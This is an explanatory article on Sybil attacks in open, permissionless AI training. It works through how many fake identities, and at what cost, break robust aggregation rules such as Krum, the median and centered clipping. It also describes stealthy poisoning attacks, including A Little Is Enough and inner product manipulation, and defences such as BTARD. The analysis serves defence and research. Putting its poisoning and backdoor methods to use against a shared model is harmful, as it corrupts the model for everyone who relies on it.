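# Sybil Attacks and the Honest-Majority Assumption in Permissionless AI Training

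## What is permissionless training, and how can one party pose as many?

Permissionless training lets anyone on the internet who meets the technical requirements help train an AI model, without approval or identification. It uses hardware that belongs to strangers, whereas large models are normally trained in data centres, where a single company owns the machines and can replace a faulty one. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) reports a 40-day run in which 330 contributor machines, most with consumer graphics cards, helped train a language model of 8.6 billion parameters over ordinary internet links.

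Some strangers will send bad work, by accident or on purpose, and most methods for protecting joint training against them depend on the bad participants being few. In a Sybil attack, one party joins under many identities to break that condition, so that a small minority of the people can make up a majority of the participants.

### One round of training

The common scheme is data parallelism. Each participant keeps a copy of the model, which is in the end a long list of numbers (the weights), and works through its own share of the training data. A participant that does this is a worker, though some systems say peer or miner. Training advances in rounds:

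1. Every worker starts with the same weights.
2. Each worker trains its copy for several steps on its own data, and so ends up with slightly different weights from everybody else.
3. Each worker reports how far its weights moved. This difference is its pseudo-gradient.
4. An aggregation rule, which is a formula for combining the reports, turns them into one update.
5. All workers apply the update and hold identical weights again.

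A pseudo-gradient sums up many training steps, whereas an ordinary gradient gives the direction for only one. Workers that share pseudo-gradients can therefore exchange data less often, which matters on a home connection. In Covenant-72B, an open run that produced a 72-billion-parameter model, each worker took 30 local steps in a 20-minute window, and the exchange then took about 70 seconds (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, *Covenant-72B*, 2026).

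In an earlier paper, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, write the whole round in one line:

$$\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \alpha \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k \Delta_k$$

Here $\theta_{t-1}$ is the old weights, $\theta_t$ is the new weights, $\Delta_k$ is worker $k$'s pseudo-gradient (the old weights minus the worker's weights at the end of the round), $\alpha$ is the step size, and $w_k$ is worker $k$'s share in the result. With a plain average over $K$ workers, every share is $1/K$. Suppose the model has a single weight, 0.50, and three workers end the round at 0.48, 0.46 and 0.47. Their pseudo-gradients are 0.02, 0.04 and 0.03, which average to 0.03, so with a step size of 1 the new weight is 0.47.

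If a fourth worker reports −0.89, the average drops to −0.20 and the new weight is 0.70, well away from the value the other three were moving it toward. A worker like this is called a Byzantine worker, after a puzzle about armies whose generals include traitors. It may send anything, through malice or a fault, and it may collude with others. Lidin and colleagues point out that where a network pays for contributions, people also send harmful updates in good faith while trying to raise their pay.

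One remedy for oversized reports is to rescale every pseudo-gradient to the same length before averaging, so that each worker contributes equally. A party that wants more influence than a single worker has must then run several workers.

Many open systems add a second role, the validator, which checks or scores the workers' contributions and helps decide which ones count. In Lidin and colleagues' system, a validator measures the model's error on a small batch of text, applies one worker's pseudo-gradient at reduced strength, and measures the error again. The improvement is the worker's score for that round. This takes a lot of computation, and in the 2025 run the validators could compare only five workers per round, so they kept a running rating of each worker, like a chess rating. Only the 15 best-rated workers contributed to the update, each with a weight of 1/15.

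Designs differ in what each worker trains and shares. Agora splits the model into seven consecutive stages and assigns each worker only one. Workers on the same stage average their weights every 20 steps and don't exchange pseudo-gradients, but the averaging still has to give each worker's weights some influence on the result.

### Who may join

In permissioned training, an operator or a consortium decides who may contribute. Only contributors on an approved list could help train INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model trained over the internet by up to 14 machines working together. Permissionless training has no such list. Lidin and colleagues describe their 2025 run, which produced a 1.2-billion-parameter model, as open to any user with an internet connection "without needing approval, coordination, or identification".

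The terms "permissioned" and "permissionless" come from research on blockchains, the shared ledgers behind Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies. In *Permissionless Consensus*, Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden (2023) define a permissioned setting as one where the designers know from the start exactly which machines will take part. They say that a permissionless setting, which drops this assumption, creates three difficulties: nobody knows in advance who the participants are, participants come and go as they please, and each can operate under any number of identifiers. They stress that these difficulties are logically independent, so solving one need not help with another.

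In training, the first problem engineers meet is machines joining and leaving, so it is easy to overlook that one party may control many of them. The Agora run maintained its speed through 669 joins and 607 departures. The software that made this possible skips machines that stop responding and sends more work to faster ones, and it would work just as smoothly if fifty of the machines had the same owner.

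Openness also varies between runs. Avraham and colleagues call their run permissionless, yet every machine entered through a gatekeeping service, the Authorizer, which verified its software, assigned it to a stage and limited how fast new machines could join. Only machines belonging to Pluralis, the company behind the run, did the averaging. In the 2025 run of Lidin and colleagues, anyone could register as a worker, but the list of 15 came from a single validator, the one with the most stake (tokens that a participant locks up as a commitment). So "permissionless" usually describes who may compute, not who combines or checks the work. This distinction matters because an attacker's false identities can fill only the roles that are open to them.

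### A participant is a key pair

A network without a list of names usually identifies its contributors by cryptographic keys. Each participant's software generates a private key, which stays secret, and a matching public key, which everyone may see. The private key signs messages, and anyone with the public key can check the signatures. The public key, or a short digest of it, serves as the participant's identity. Agora uses a networking library called libp2p, which identifies each machine by such a digest, according to libp2p's *Peers*. A computer can generate a key pair in a fraction of a second. Creating a user account on Ethereum, one of the largest blockchains, is free, according to *Ethereum accounts*.

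If two updates carry valid signatures from the same key, the same party (or someone who has its key) sent both. But signatures don't show whether updates signed with different keys came from different parties. In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), John Douceur of Microsoft Research observed that most earlier research on electronic identity had concentrated on making identities persistent and hard to forge, and much less on making sure they were distinct. He distinguished the entity, which is the actual party, from the identity, which is all the rest of the system has to go on, so a network that counts its participants is counting identities.

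Lidin and colleagues estimated how many participants had contributed to Covenant-72B by counting registration numbers on the blockchain, and found at least 70. They call this a lower bound on the number of distinct participants, since a registration number can pass from one owner to the next. That reasoning is sound if nobody held more than one number at once, but if somebody held ten, the true figure could be lower than 70.

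Even when a key is free to create, getting it accepted into the network may still require something of its owner. The admission cost is what an owner must give up, in money, computation, time or disclosure, to have one more identity accepted. Both of the runs by Lidin and colleagues took place on Bittensor, a blockchain network divided into "subnets" that each pay for one kind of digital work. Each key needs its own registration number in each subnet it joins, and the number has a price in the network's token, TAO. Under the default rules in Bittensor's *Mining*, each registration raises the price by 26 percent, and between registrations the price halves about every 72 minutes, down to a floor of 0.0005 TAO.

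At Bittensor's default settings, the price of a place depends much more on how quickly an attacker buys than on how many places they buy. Someone who buys ten places in immediate succession pays about 35 times the starting price in total. But each purchase raises the price by 26 percent, and that rise disappears in 24 minutes, a third of the halving period. An attacker who waits that long between purchases can therefore buy all ten at the starting price, provided nobody else is buying. A subnet also has only 256 places by default. Once they are full, a newcomer replaces whichever participant earns least, so a false identity that earns nothing will not last long after its initial period of protection.

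### The Sybil attack

In a Sybil attack, one party operates many identities, called Sybil identities, to gain influence that was meant to be spread across many parties. Douceur gave the attack its standard description and proved that, without a central authority, no system can rule it out except under unrealistic assumptions. His colleague Brian Zill suggested the name, after *Sybil*, a book about a woman diagnosed with what is now called dissociative identity disorder.

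People run false identities in a training network for different reasons, and the reasons call for different defences.

An attacker may pose as many participants to gain influence over the shared model. It may want the model to perform badly or to contain a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only on inputs the attacker chooses. *Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records* (Tertulino, Almeida and Alencar, 2026) describes the problem for hospitals that jointly train a model to predict patient deaths. Whoever combines ten incoming updates cannot tell whether they come from ten hospitals or from one adversary with ten accounts. If ten real hospitals also take part and every account's update counts equally, the adversary supplies half of the average.

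An attacker can also gain outsized influence without false identities. As Tertulino and colleagues note, many systems weight each participant by the amount of data it declares, so one account can be enough if it overstates its data. A designer can prevent this by weighting all accounts equally, in which case the attacker needs to open more accounts instead.

An attacker may pose as many workers to collect extra rewards, and may not care about the model. Lidin and colleagues describe the simplest version, in which someone registers several times and uploads the same pseudo-gradient under each registration. They discourage splitting hardware across registrations by making rewards grow with the square of a worker's score. If scores rose in proportion to hardware, someone who registered ten GPUs separately would earn about a tenth of what they would earn by registering all ten as one worker.

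Registering ten times becomes worthwhile when the ten registrations share one good result, computed once with all ten processors, because each copy then earns the full reward. To detect such copying, the system also assigns each worker its own slice of data and checks whether the worker's update helps more on that slice than on random text. A copied update should show no such advantage.

**Control of votes or checks.** Some networks let participants decide together whether to accept a new version of the model. *OpenCLAW-Nexus* (2026), a design for joint training without a central server, includes a test in which an adversary freely creates identities that vote on whether a candidate model should replace the current one. With a fixed set of voters, classical protocols give the right outcome as long as fewer than a third of the voters are faulty. An adversary who can create voters freely can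 break that condition by adding identities until they make up a third of the total.

A party that poses as many can defeat a check even when there is no formal vote. The systems that Douceur had in mind often give the same task to several machines and rely on the honest ones to expose a bad result. If one party owns all the machines, it can make their answers agree, and the check passes even if the answers are wrong. The same can happen in a training network that has two workers repeat a computation to catch cheating. Limiting the number of checkers does not solve the problem by itself. On Bittensor, at most 64 of a subnet's 256 places can go to validators by default, but each validator is a registered key, and one party can hold several. The network also needs a rule for how much weight each validator's opinion gets.

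Farming rewards takes money from honest participants and may eventually drive them away. Influence over the model and control of the checks directly affect what the finished model does, so the rest of this discussion focuses on them. A party can combine the two by using its control of the checks to approve its own updates.

Designers usually protect a system by assuming an honest majority, meaning that more than half of the participants, or in some cases more than two thirds, follow the protocol, and proving that the system behaves well under that assumption. Even defences against false identities can rely on it. In a design like Agora's, where nobody is supposed to hold the whole model, a party with one worker at every stage could piece the model together. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) proposes applying random transformations at the boundaries between stages so that the pieces do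 not fit together, but the security of this scheme also depends on most participants being honest.

In a permissioned network, an operator can assess an honest-majority assumption by going down the list of members and asking how many might plausibly be corrupt or collude. In an open network, the list is whatever people have chosen to register, and the attacker's fraction of it depends on how many keys the attacker generates and gets admitted. A guarantee that depends on that fraction offers little protection if one party can choose it.

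## What do Byzantine-robust aggregation rules guarantee, and why only below one half?

A Byzantine-robust aggregation rule replaces the plain average with a formula that keeps the combined update near the average of the honest workers' reports, as long as there are few enough Byzantine workers. They must nearly always make up less than half of the total, and for some rules the limit is lower.

A single malicious worker can badly distort a plain average. Suppose a model has one weight, and five honest workers report 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 for it. Their average is 1.04. If a sixth worker, run by an attacker, sends −10, the average falls to −0.8, but the median (the middle value when the reports are sorted) stays at 1.0. If three more malicious workers also send −10, the average falls to −3.87, but the median falls only to 0.9, which is still a value an honest worker sent.

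Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* that one Byzantine worker who knows what the others sent can dictate the exact result of any rule that adds up the reports with fixed non-zero weights. For example, if five honest reports total 5.2, the attacker can make the average of all six equal −5 by sending (−5 × 6) − 5.2 = −35.2. Most of the theory assumes that attackers have this knowledge and can coordinate, so that the guarantees do not depend on attackers being badly informed.

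### How the main rules work

With billions of weights instead of one, each report is a vector, and the middle of a set of vectors can be defined in more than one way. The coordinate-wise median takes the median of each weight separately. It needs no settings, but it can discard information that the average keeps. If three workers report (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), the average is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), but the coordinate-wise median is (0, 0, 0).

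The trimmed mean sorts the reports for each weight, discards the $f$ largest and the $f$ smallest, and averages the rest. Here $f$ is an upper bound on the number of Byzantine workers, and somebody has to choose it before training starts. With the six reports above and $f = 1$, the rule drops −10 and 1.2 and averages the other four to 1.0. If a second attacker joins and nobody raises $f$, one of the two −10s remains after trimming and the result is −1.2. Setting $f$ too high is safer but discards more honest reports than necessary.

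The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the reports. For a single weight, it is the ordinary median. The average instead minimizes the total *squared* distance, so a report pulls harder on it the further away it lies. Every report pulls equally hard on the geometric median at any distance, so an attacker gains little by exaggerating.

Krum, proposed by Blanchard and colleagues, outputs one of the reports instead of a blend. Two colluding attackers can defeat a simpler rule that picks the report with the smallest total squared distance to all the others. One sends a distant value to shift the average, and the other sends a value equal to the resulting average. In the running example, attackers who send −65.2 and −10 bring the average of all seven reports to −10, and the simpler rule picks −10.

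Krum therefore leaves distant reports out of the comparison. Each report's score is the sum of its squared distances to its $n - f - 2$ nearest neighbours, where $n$ is the number of workers, and Krum outputs the report with the lowest score. With one attacker among six workers, Krum compares each report with three neighbours. The two reports of 1.0 score 0.02 each, 1.2 scores 0.09, and −10 scores about 361, so Krum outputs 1.0.

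Blanchard and colleagues proved their guarantee for $2f + 2 < n$, which is slightly stricter than an honest majority. With four attackers among nine workers, most workers are honest but this condition fails. Krum again compares each report with its three nearest neighbours, and every −10 has exactly three identical companions, so its score is zero and Krum returns −10. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022) fixes this by leaving only the $f$ most distant reports out of each comparison, where the original leaves out $f + 1$. Each −10 then has one honest report among its neighbours, which raises its score to about 119, and the output is 1.0. The adapted version tolerates any $f$ below $n/2$.

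Multi-Krum averages the $q$ reports with the lowest scores, so that more than one honest worker's effort counts. With one attacker and $q = 3$, it averages 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1 to get 1.03. Both versions compute the distance between every pair of reports, which takes much more computation as the network grows.

The original proof for Krum also requires the honest reports to agree closely. With 11 workers, four of them Byzantine, the true gradient must be almost 16 times as long as the typical error in one worker's estimate. Workers can shrink that error by using larger batches of data, but the gradient also shrinks as training approaches a good model, so the condition gets harder to meet over time. Later proofs for the adapted version don't need this condition.

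Centered clipping doesn't select reports at all. It limits how far any one of them can pull. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, start from a guess $v$, by default the previous round's result, and shorten each report's deviation from it to at most a radius $\tau$:

$$v_{\text{new}} = v + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i - v)\,\min\left(1, \frac{\tau}{\|x_i - v\|}\right)$$

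Here $x_i$ is worker $i$'s report. With a starting point of 1.0 and a radius of 0.2, the formula shrinks the attacker's deviation from −11 to −0.2 and leaves the honest deviations unchanged. The result is 1.0 with one attacker and 0.93 with four. The formula does not contain $f$, but somebody must match the radius to the spread of the honest reports. The 2020 proof covers networks with at most 10 percent Byzantine workers. *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* (Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx, 2026) gives a closely related estimator an error coefficient of $2f/(n-3f)$, which is finite only while fewer than a third of workers are Byzantine.

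| Rule | Chosen in advance | Guarantee proved for | One attacker, $n=6$ | Four attackers, $n=9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | nothing | $f = 0$ | −0.8 | −3.87 |
| Coordinate-wise median | nothing | $f < n/2$ | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Trimmed mean | $f$ | $f < n/2$ | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Geometric median | nothing | $f < n/2$ | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Krum, original | $f$ | $2f+2 < n$ | 1.0 | −10 |
| Krum, adapted | $f$ | $f < n/2$ | 1.0 | 1.0 |
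| Multi-Krum, original, $q=3$ | $f$ and $q$ | $2f+2 < n$ | 1.03 | −10 |
| Centered clipping, one step | radius and starting guess | $f \le n/10$ | 1.0 | 0.93 |

The entry "Nothing" in the second column slightly understates what a user needs to know. Anyone can compute a median without knowing $f$, but a user who relies on the result must still assume that $f$ is below $n/2$, and needs a figure for $f$ to know how large the error might be. None of these rules measures $f$. In *Robust and Efficient Collaborative Learning*, El Mrini, Farhadkhani and Guerraoui (2025) call the number of attackers that a participant may face crucial information for designing a rule, and say that finding it is one of the main technical difficulties of training without a server.

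### The guarantee

For years each rule came with its own proof under its own assumptions. Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, replaced most of these with a single definition, which the theory still used in 2026. A rule $F$ is $(f, \kappa)$-robust if, for any reports $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and any group $S$ of $n - f$ workers,

$$\left\|F(x_1,\dots,x_n) - \bar{x}_S\right\|^2 \le \frac{\kappa}{|S|}\sum_{i \in S}\left\|x_i - \bar{x}_S\right\|^2$$

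where $\bar{x}_S$ is the group's average. The left side is the squared error of the rule's output, if $S$ happens to be the honest group. The right side is the variance of that group's reports times a coefficient $\kappa$. The inequality has to hold for every possible group because nobody knows which one is honest. If the honest workers agree exactly, the rule must return their common value, whatever the attackers send. If they disagree, the attackers have some room.

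The amount of room depends on $\kappa$, which no rule can bring below $f/(n-2f)$. With 100 workers, this minimum is 0.125 for 10 attackers, 0.5 for 25, 2 for 40 and 24.5 for 49. With 50 attackers the denominator is zero, so no guarantee is left. A rule's breakdown point is the fraction of attackers at which its guarantee ends, and for any such rule it is at most one half.

Actual rules do somewhat worse than the minimum. For 10 attackers among 100 workers, the proved coefficients are 0.84 for the trimmed mean, about 5.1 for the two medians and 6.75 for the adapted Krum. The trimmed mean's coefficient shrinks toward zero as attackers become rarer, but the others do not. An operator who expects very few attackers therefore has a reason to prefer trimming, even though a median needs no settings.

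Training repeats the aggregation thousands of times, and small errors might add up. Ruan, Wang and Liu (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD*, worked out what happens over a whole run of $T$ rounds when each worker sends its momentum, a running average of its own recent gradients:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\mathbb{E}\left\|\nabla L(\theta_t)\right\|^2 \lesssim \frac{1}{1-\kappa B^2}\left[\frac{\Delta_0 + (1+\kappa)\sigma^2}{\sqrt{T}} + \kappa G^2\right]$$

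The sign $\lesssim$ means "at most, up to a constant factor". $L$ is the honest workers' average error on their data, and its gradient $\nabla L$ is zero at a model that no small change improves. The left side measures how far training is, on average, from such a model. $\Delta_0$ is the gap between the starting error and the lowest possible error, $\sigma^2$ is the noise from using small random batches, and $G$ and $B$ measure how much the honest workers' data differ. The first term in the brackets shrinks toward zero as training goes on, but the second remains. The second term grows with $\kappa$, and so with the fraction of attackers.

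Ruan and colleagues also showed that no proof could remove the second term for every rule that satisfies the definition. For any $\kappa$ in the permitted range, there is a training problem and a rule satisfying the definition for which an error of that size remains. Their theorem assumes a trusted server and workers that report after every step, so it does not cover a run like Covenant-72B, whose workers take 30 local steps before reporting.

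### Why the limit is one half

Suppose five of ten workers send 0 and the other five send 1. The honest workers agree exactly, so a robust rule must return 0 if they are the ones who sent 0, and 1 if they are the ones who sent 1. But the server receives the same ten numbers either way, so any rule must return the same answer in both cases and be wrong in at least one.

Randomizing the rule doesn't help. Whatever number it returns, the distances from that number to 0 and to 1 add up to at least 1, so in one of the two cases the expected error is at least one half. This bound grows in proportion to the distance between the two camps, which can be arbitrarily large, so the error has no upper limit. *Approximate Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Distributed Optimization* (Liu, Gupta and Vaidya, 2021) proves the corresponding result for the outcome of training rather than for a single round. Once $f$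 reaches $n/2$, no deterministic algorithm can guarantee a model within any fixed distance of the one that best fits the honest workers' data.

An uneven version of the example gives the minimum value of $\kappa$. Suppose five of nine workers send 0 and four send 1. If the five are the honest ones, the rule has to return 0. But the honest group could also be the four that sent 1 and one that sent 0, and then the right answer is 0.8. The squared error is then 0.64 and the group's variance is 0.16, so $\kappa$ must be at least 4, which is $f/(n-2f)$ for $f = 4$ and $n = 9$. When attackers make up less than half of the workers, they can no longer force an arbitrary answer, but they can still force a squared error proportional to the variance among the honest workers.

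The argument assumes that the server has no evidence except the reports. Rules said to survive a dishonest majority add other evidence. *Bant* (Molodtsov, Medyakov and colleagues, 2026), for example, uses a dataset that the server holds and trusts. Its review of earlier defences found that methods based on clipping, momentum, validation tests and recomputation all still require most devices to be honest.

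Protocols in which participants vote without a trusted server often require the faulty share to be below one third, rather than one half. Without an honest server to give everybody the same result, a faulty participant can tell different people different things, and on a network with unpredictable delays nobody can distinguish a participant that refuses to answer from one that is slow. If 33 of 100 voters are faulty, the protocol can't wait for more than 67 votes, since the other 33 may never come. Any two groups of 67 share at least 34 voters, at least one of whom is honest and will not back two contradictory decisions. With 34 faulty voters, the protocol can wait for only 66 votes. Two groups of 66 may share as few as 32 voters, all of whom may be faulty, so the network can approve two incompatible results.

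Liu and colleagues note that a fully connected group of peers can imitate a trusted server as long as $f$ is below $n/3$, using a protocol that forces each sender to send everyone the same message. Training doesn't always need exact agreement. In the serverless design of El Mrini and colleagues, each participant fetches models from a random sample of others and applies a robust rule to them. Honest participants end up with similar but not identical models, and the theory allows attackers to make up as much as one half of the network. However, attackers must also be a minority in every sample that every honest participant draws, in every round. The sample size needed for the proof grows quickly as the attackers' share approaches one half, and the experiments tested shares up to 20 percent.

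### When honest workers have different data

The second term in Ruan and colleagues' bound comes from differences in the workers' data. A hospital that treats mostly elderly patients will send different updates from a children's hospital. As Gaucher and colleagues put it, nobody can distinguish a Byzantine participant from an honest one whose data are unusual, so a rule that removes outliers to block attacks also removes some honest information.

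The standard way to measure the differences is to ask how far each honest worker's gradient lies from the honest average. $G$ captures the part of the disagreement that remains even at the best common model, and $B$ captures the part that grows with the length of the gradient. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, proved that $B$ lowers the breakdown point itself, from $1/2$ to

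$$\frac{1}{2+B^2}$$

so that with $B^2 = 2$, for instance, no algorithm can give any guarantee once a quarter of the workers are Byzantine. Below that point every algorithm still faces problems on which its error is at least proportional to $\frac{f}{n-(2+B^2)f}\,G^2$.

The proof is a subtler form of the two-camps argument. One camp of $f$ workers has data that pull the model strongly toward some point $z$, a second camp of $f$ workers pulls it just as strongly toward zero, and the remaining workers pull it weakly toward zero. Either camp could be the Byzantine one. If the first camp is honest, the right model is close to $z$, because the remaining workers' pull hardly matters. If the second is honest, the right model is zero. Most workers are honest in both cases, but most of the honest workers pull too weakly to determine which model is right. A larger $B$ allows the weak pull to be weaker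 still, so the argument works with smaller camps.

Allouah and colleagues tested this on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images. Ten honest workers each held images of only one digit, and between one and nine attackers sent their gradients with the sign reversed. They tried the trimmed mean, Krum and both medians, each with an extra step to reduce differences between reports. All four failed once more than a quarter of the workers were Byzantine.

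That extra step, nearest neighbour mixing, comes from *Fixing by Mixing*. It replaces each report with the average of its $n-f$ nearest reports before the main rule runs. This makes the coefficients of the medians and Krum shrink with the fraction of attackers, as the trimmed mean's does. It also takes $f$ as an input. Bucketing, a fix that takes less computation, first averages the reports in small random groups, but it can lower the breakdown point. *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* (2026) notes that groups of two can cut it from one half to one quarter in the worst case. With ten workers in five pairs, three attackers (30 percent of the workers) in different pairs corrupt three of the five averages (60 percent of the main rule's inputs).

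An open training run can avoid much of this trouble by giving workers random slices of one large body of text, which resemble each other far more than the records of different hospitals do. But robust rules can also fail when all workers draw from the same data. Karimireddy and colleagues trained 16 workers, with no attackers, on a version of MNIST in which half the images belonged to one class, a quarter to the next, and so on. Krum and the median rules learned only the two most common classes and stayed at about 75 percent accuracy, because gradients from rare classes looked like outliers. Centered clipping and the trimmed mean did not have this problem. Language data contain many rare cases, so the choice of rule may matter for language models even without an attacker.

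### What a minority can still do

A robust rule removes the benefit of sending extreme values, so attackers have adapted by sending values that look ordinary. In the five-value example, four attackers who send 0.9 produce the same median as four who send −10. In both cases the median is 0.9, while the honest average is 1.04. If the attackers push in the same direction every round, these small errors can add up to a different model.

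Two attacks from 2019 showed that an aggregate can stay within the range of the honest values and still harm training. The attack in *A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg) hides a small shift inside the natural spread of the honest gradients, so that no single round looks suspicious. Inner product manipulation, introduced in *Fall of Empires* (Xie, Koyejo and Gupta), tries to make the combined update point away from the true gradient, so that training makes the model worse. In that paper's smallest example, three honest values of −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3 average 0.1, and two attackers send −4 and −2. The median of all five is −0.1, which is within the honest range, as guaranteed, but has the wrong sign.

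Karimireddy and colleagues proved that such attacks exploit a weakness shared by almost every rule then in use. If a rule ignores what each worker sent in earlier rounds, attackers can always cause an error proportional to their fraction of the workers times the noise in the honest gradients, however long training lasts. As a remedy, they proposed momentum, which also appears in the later bound of Ruan and colleagues. When each worker averages its gradients over, say, the last ten rounds, the honest workers' random errors largely cancel and their reports become more similar. Averaging doesn't cancel a steady push in one direction, so attackers have to push less to avoid standing out.

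It works fairly well in tests. Karimireddy and colleagues trained an image classifier with 25 workers, 5 of them Byzantine in most tests and 11 under inner product manipulation. Momentum generally improved every rule, and centered clipping with momentum did almost as well as training without attackers. Ruan and colleagues used 17 workers with dissimilar data, 4 of them Byzantine, and tested both reversed signs and *A Little Is Enough*. Momentum helped throughout, but every rule still did worse than averaging the honest workers alone. With strongly dissimilar data, the rules did worse than averaging even when all 17 workers were honest.

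Momentum also depends on recognising the same worker from one round to the next. If the set of Byzantine workers can change every round, the error that Karimireddy and colleagues proved for memoryless rules applies to every algorithm. They call Sybil attacks a valid concern here and suggest registering all participants beforehand, perhaps with some form of identification.

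## How do free identities void the guarantee?

Each robust rule has a proof that holds while Byzantine workers stay below some fraction of the total. In an open network, an attacker can work out how many identities it takes to reach that fraction. If $h$ honest workers take part and the attacker registers $s$ identities, its share of the network is $s/(h+s)$. Setting this share equal to a target $d$ and solving for $s$ gives

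$$s = \frac{d}{1-d}\,h$$

rounded up to a whole number. Maleki, Sainz and colleagues (2026), in *Identity Amortization*, use the same formula for any system that gives each accepted identity one vote. Against 24 honest workers, an attacker needs 6 identities for a fifth of the network, 12 for a third and 24 for a half. Some of the guarantees end well before a half:

| What ends | Attacker's share | Identities needed against 24 honest workers |
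|---|---|---|
| The 2020 proof for centered clipping | just over 1/10 | 3 |
| Any guarantee, if honest data differ with $B^2 = 2$ | 1/4 | 8 |
| Safe voting without a trusted server, on a network with unpredictable delays | 1/3 | 12 |
| The proof for the original Krum | about 48% | 22 |
| Any guarantee for any robust rule | 1/2 | 24 |

In the earlier example, five honest workers report 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, and every attacker sends −10. With four attackers, the median is 0.9, which is still an honest value. With five, there are ten reports, so the median is halfway between the fifth and sixth values, −10 and 0.9, which is −4.55. With six, the median is −10, or whatever other number the attackers agree on.

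Centered clipping only delays this. With six attackers, a starting point of 1.0 and a radius of 0.2, the first round gives 0.91, which looks harmless. But the next round starts from 0.91, and six clipped pulls downward always outweigh five upward. If everyone keeps sending the same values, the result drifts down for about 600 rounds and settles near −9.8.

The theorems still hold, but they guarantee a good result only if attackers are few enough, and in an open network the attacker decides whether that condition is met. The network's protection is then the cost of an attack, which is $s$ times the admission cost of one identity. If admission is free, the attack costs nothing for any $s$.

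### What the identities cost

At Bittensor's floor price of 0.0005 TAO, 24 registrations cost 0.012 TAO. If nobody else is buying, an attacker who spaces out the purchases to keep the price at the floor needs a little over nine hours. A registered worker doesn't automatically influence the model (the 2025 run on Bittensor averaged only the 15 best-rated workers), but a rule that counted all registered workers equally would have no protection beyond the cost and time of registering.

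Requiring a phone number adds little to the price of a fake identity. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* describes an index of what sellers charge for fake account verifications on more than 500 platforms. Min (2025) reported prices as low as 8 cents in *Cheap online fake accounts make misinformation a ‘thriving underground market’, study finds*. According to Maleki and colleagues, the average across platforms in the year to July 2025 was $0.26 for a US number and $0.10 for a British one. If a training network required the same kind of verification and sellers charged the same, 24 US identities would cost $6.24.

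Even these figures can be too high, because multiplying $s$ by the price of one identity assumes that the attacker pays the price $s$ times. Often one phone number can verify several accounts, and one network address can host several servers. Maleki and colleagues write the cost of $s$ identities as

$$K\left\lceil \frac{s}{m} \right\rceil + s\,c$$

where $K$ is the price of the shared resource, $m$ is the number of identities it can support, and $c$ is whatever the attacker has to pay for each identity separately. The brackets mean rounding up. They took prices from a study of Google accounts in 2013–2014, in which a verification code cost $0.14, a SIM card cost between $0.14 and $0.42, and the separate cost per account was about half a cent. They assumed that one card could verify five accounts. On those numbers, 24 accounts cost $3.50 if each one has its own code, and $0.84 if they share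 five of the cheapest SIM cards. For large numbers of accounts, pricing each one separately overstates the attacker's cost by a factor of 1.6 to 4.3, depending on the price of a card.

Raising the price of a code can therefore burden honest participants instead of attackers, because an honest participant who needs one account buys a code, while an attacker buys SIM cards. Maleki and colleagues calculated that, with cards at $0.42, adding one cent to the price of a code costs the honest participant a cent and the attacker nothing. Limiting each number to three accounts removes the attacker's saving at no extra cost to someone with one account, but the network then has to record which number is behind each account.

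Operators sometimes loosen such limits for good reasons. Tor, an anonymous browsing network run by volunteers, limits how many relays (servers) can share a network address, and raised that limit from two to eight during 2023. Maleki and colleagues counted 2,814 relays in one role where each relay counts equally. An attacker would have to add 938 to control a quarter of the relays in that role, which took 469 addresses under the old limit and takes 118 under the new one. In their model, the higher limit cuts the cost of the attack by 8 to 72 percent, depending on how expensive an address is compared with running a relay. These modelled costs don't show whether anyone exploited the change.

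### Choosing the limit and banning offenders

Several rules take $f$, the assumed maximum number of attackers, as a setting. The operator chooses $f$ before the attacker registers. If a network of 24 honest workers uses a trimmed mean with $f = 6$, an attacker who knows the setting can register seven identities, so that one extreme value survives the trimming.

The operator can see the total grow from 24 to 48, but doesn't know how many of the newcomers are real volunteers and how many are fake identities. If the operator treats all the newcomers as suspects and sets $f = 24$, the trimmed mean drops the 24 highest and 24 lowest reports, leaving nothing to average. If the operator trusts them all, the attacker may control half the network. Looking for suspiciously similar updates doesn't reliably identify the fakes either. Tertulino and colleagues assume an attacker who can perturb each identity's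 update separately to avoid that check, or train on real data with inverted labels so that the updates have an ordinary size.

Banning offenders looks more promising. *Secure Distributed Training at Scale* (Gorbunov, Borzunov et al., 2021) introduces BTARD, a protocol for training a model collaboratively without a trusted server. A public random seed determines which data each worker uses at each step, so anyone can recompute anyone else's gradient. After every step, the protocol randomly picks some workers as validators, and each recomputes one other worker's gradient. If the result doesn't match, the other workers repeat the calculation and ban either the cheater or the false accuser.

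With $m$ validators among $n$ workers, of whom a fraction $\delta$ are Byzantine, the chance that an honest validator catches a given cheater at each step is about $m(1-\delta)/n$. In the main experiments, 7 of 16 workers were Byzantine. With one validator, that chance is at first about 3.5 percent, so an attacker can expect around 28 bad steps before a ban. In the image-classification tests, all seven were usually banned within 150 steps of starting their attack. With stronger clipping and two validators, the model quickly recovered its earlier accuracy after every attack tried.

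The proof behind BTARD depends on this finite number of bad steps. A fixed set of attackers can do only limited damage before all of them are banned, and a long enough training run makes up for it. But if a banned party can come back under a new key, it gets about 28 more bad steps each time, and the total damage has no limit. Gorbunov and colleagues acknowledge that an open run can't ban attackers for good. They propose that newcomers do a long stretch of honest work before their gradients count, so a banned party would have to do that work each time it returned.

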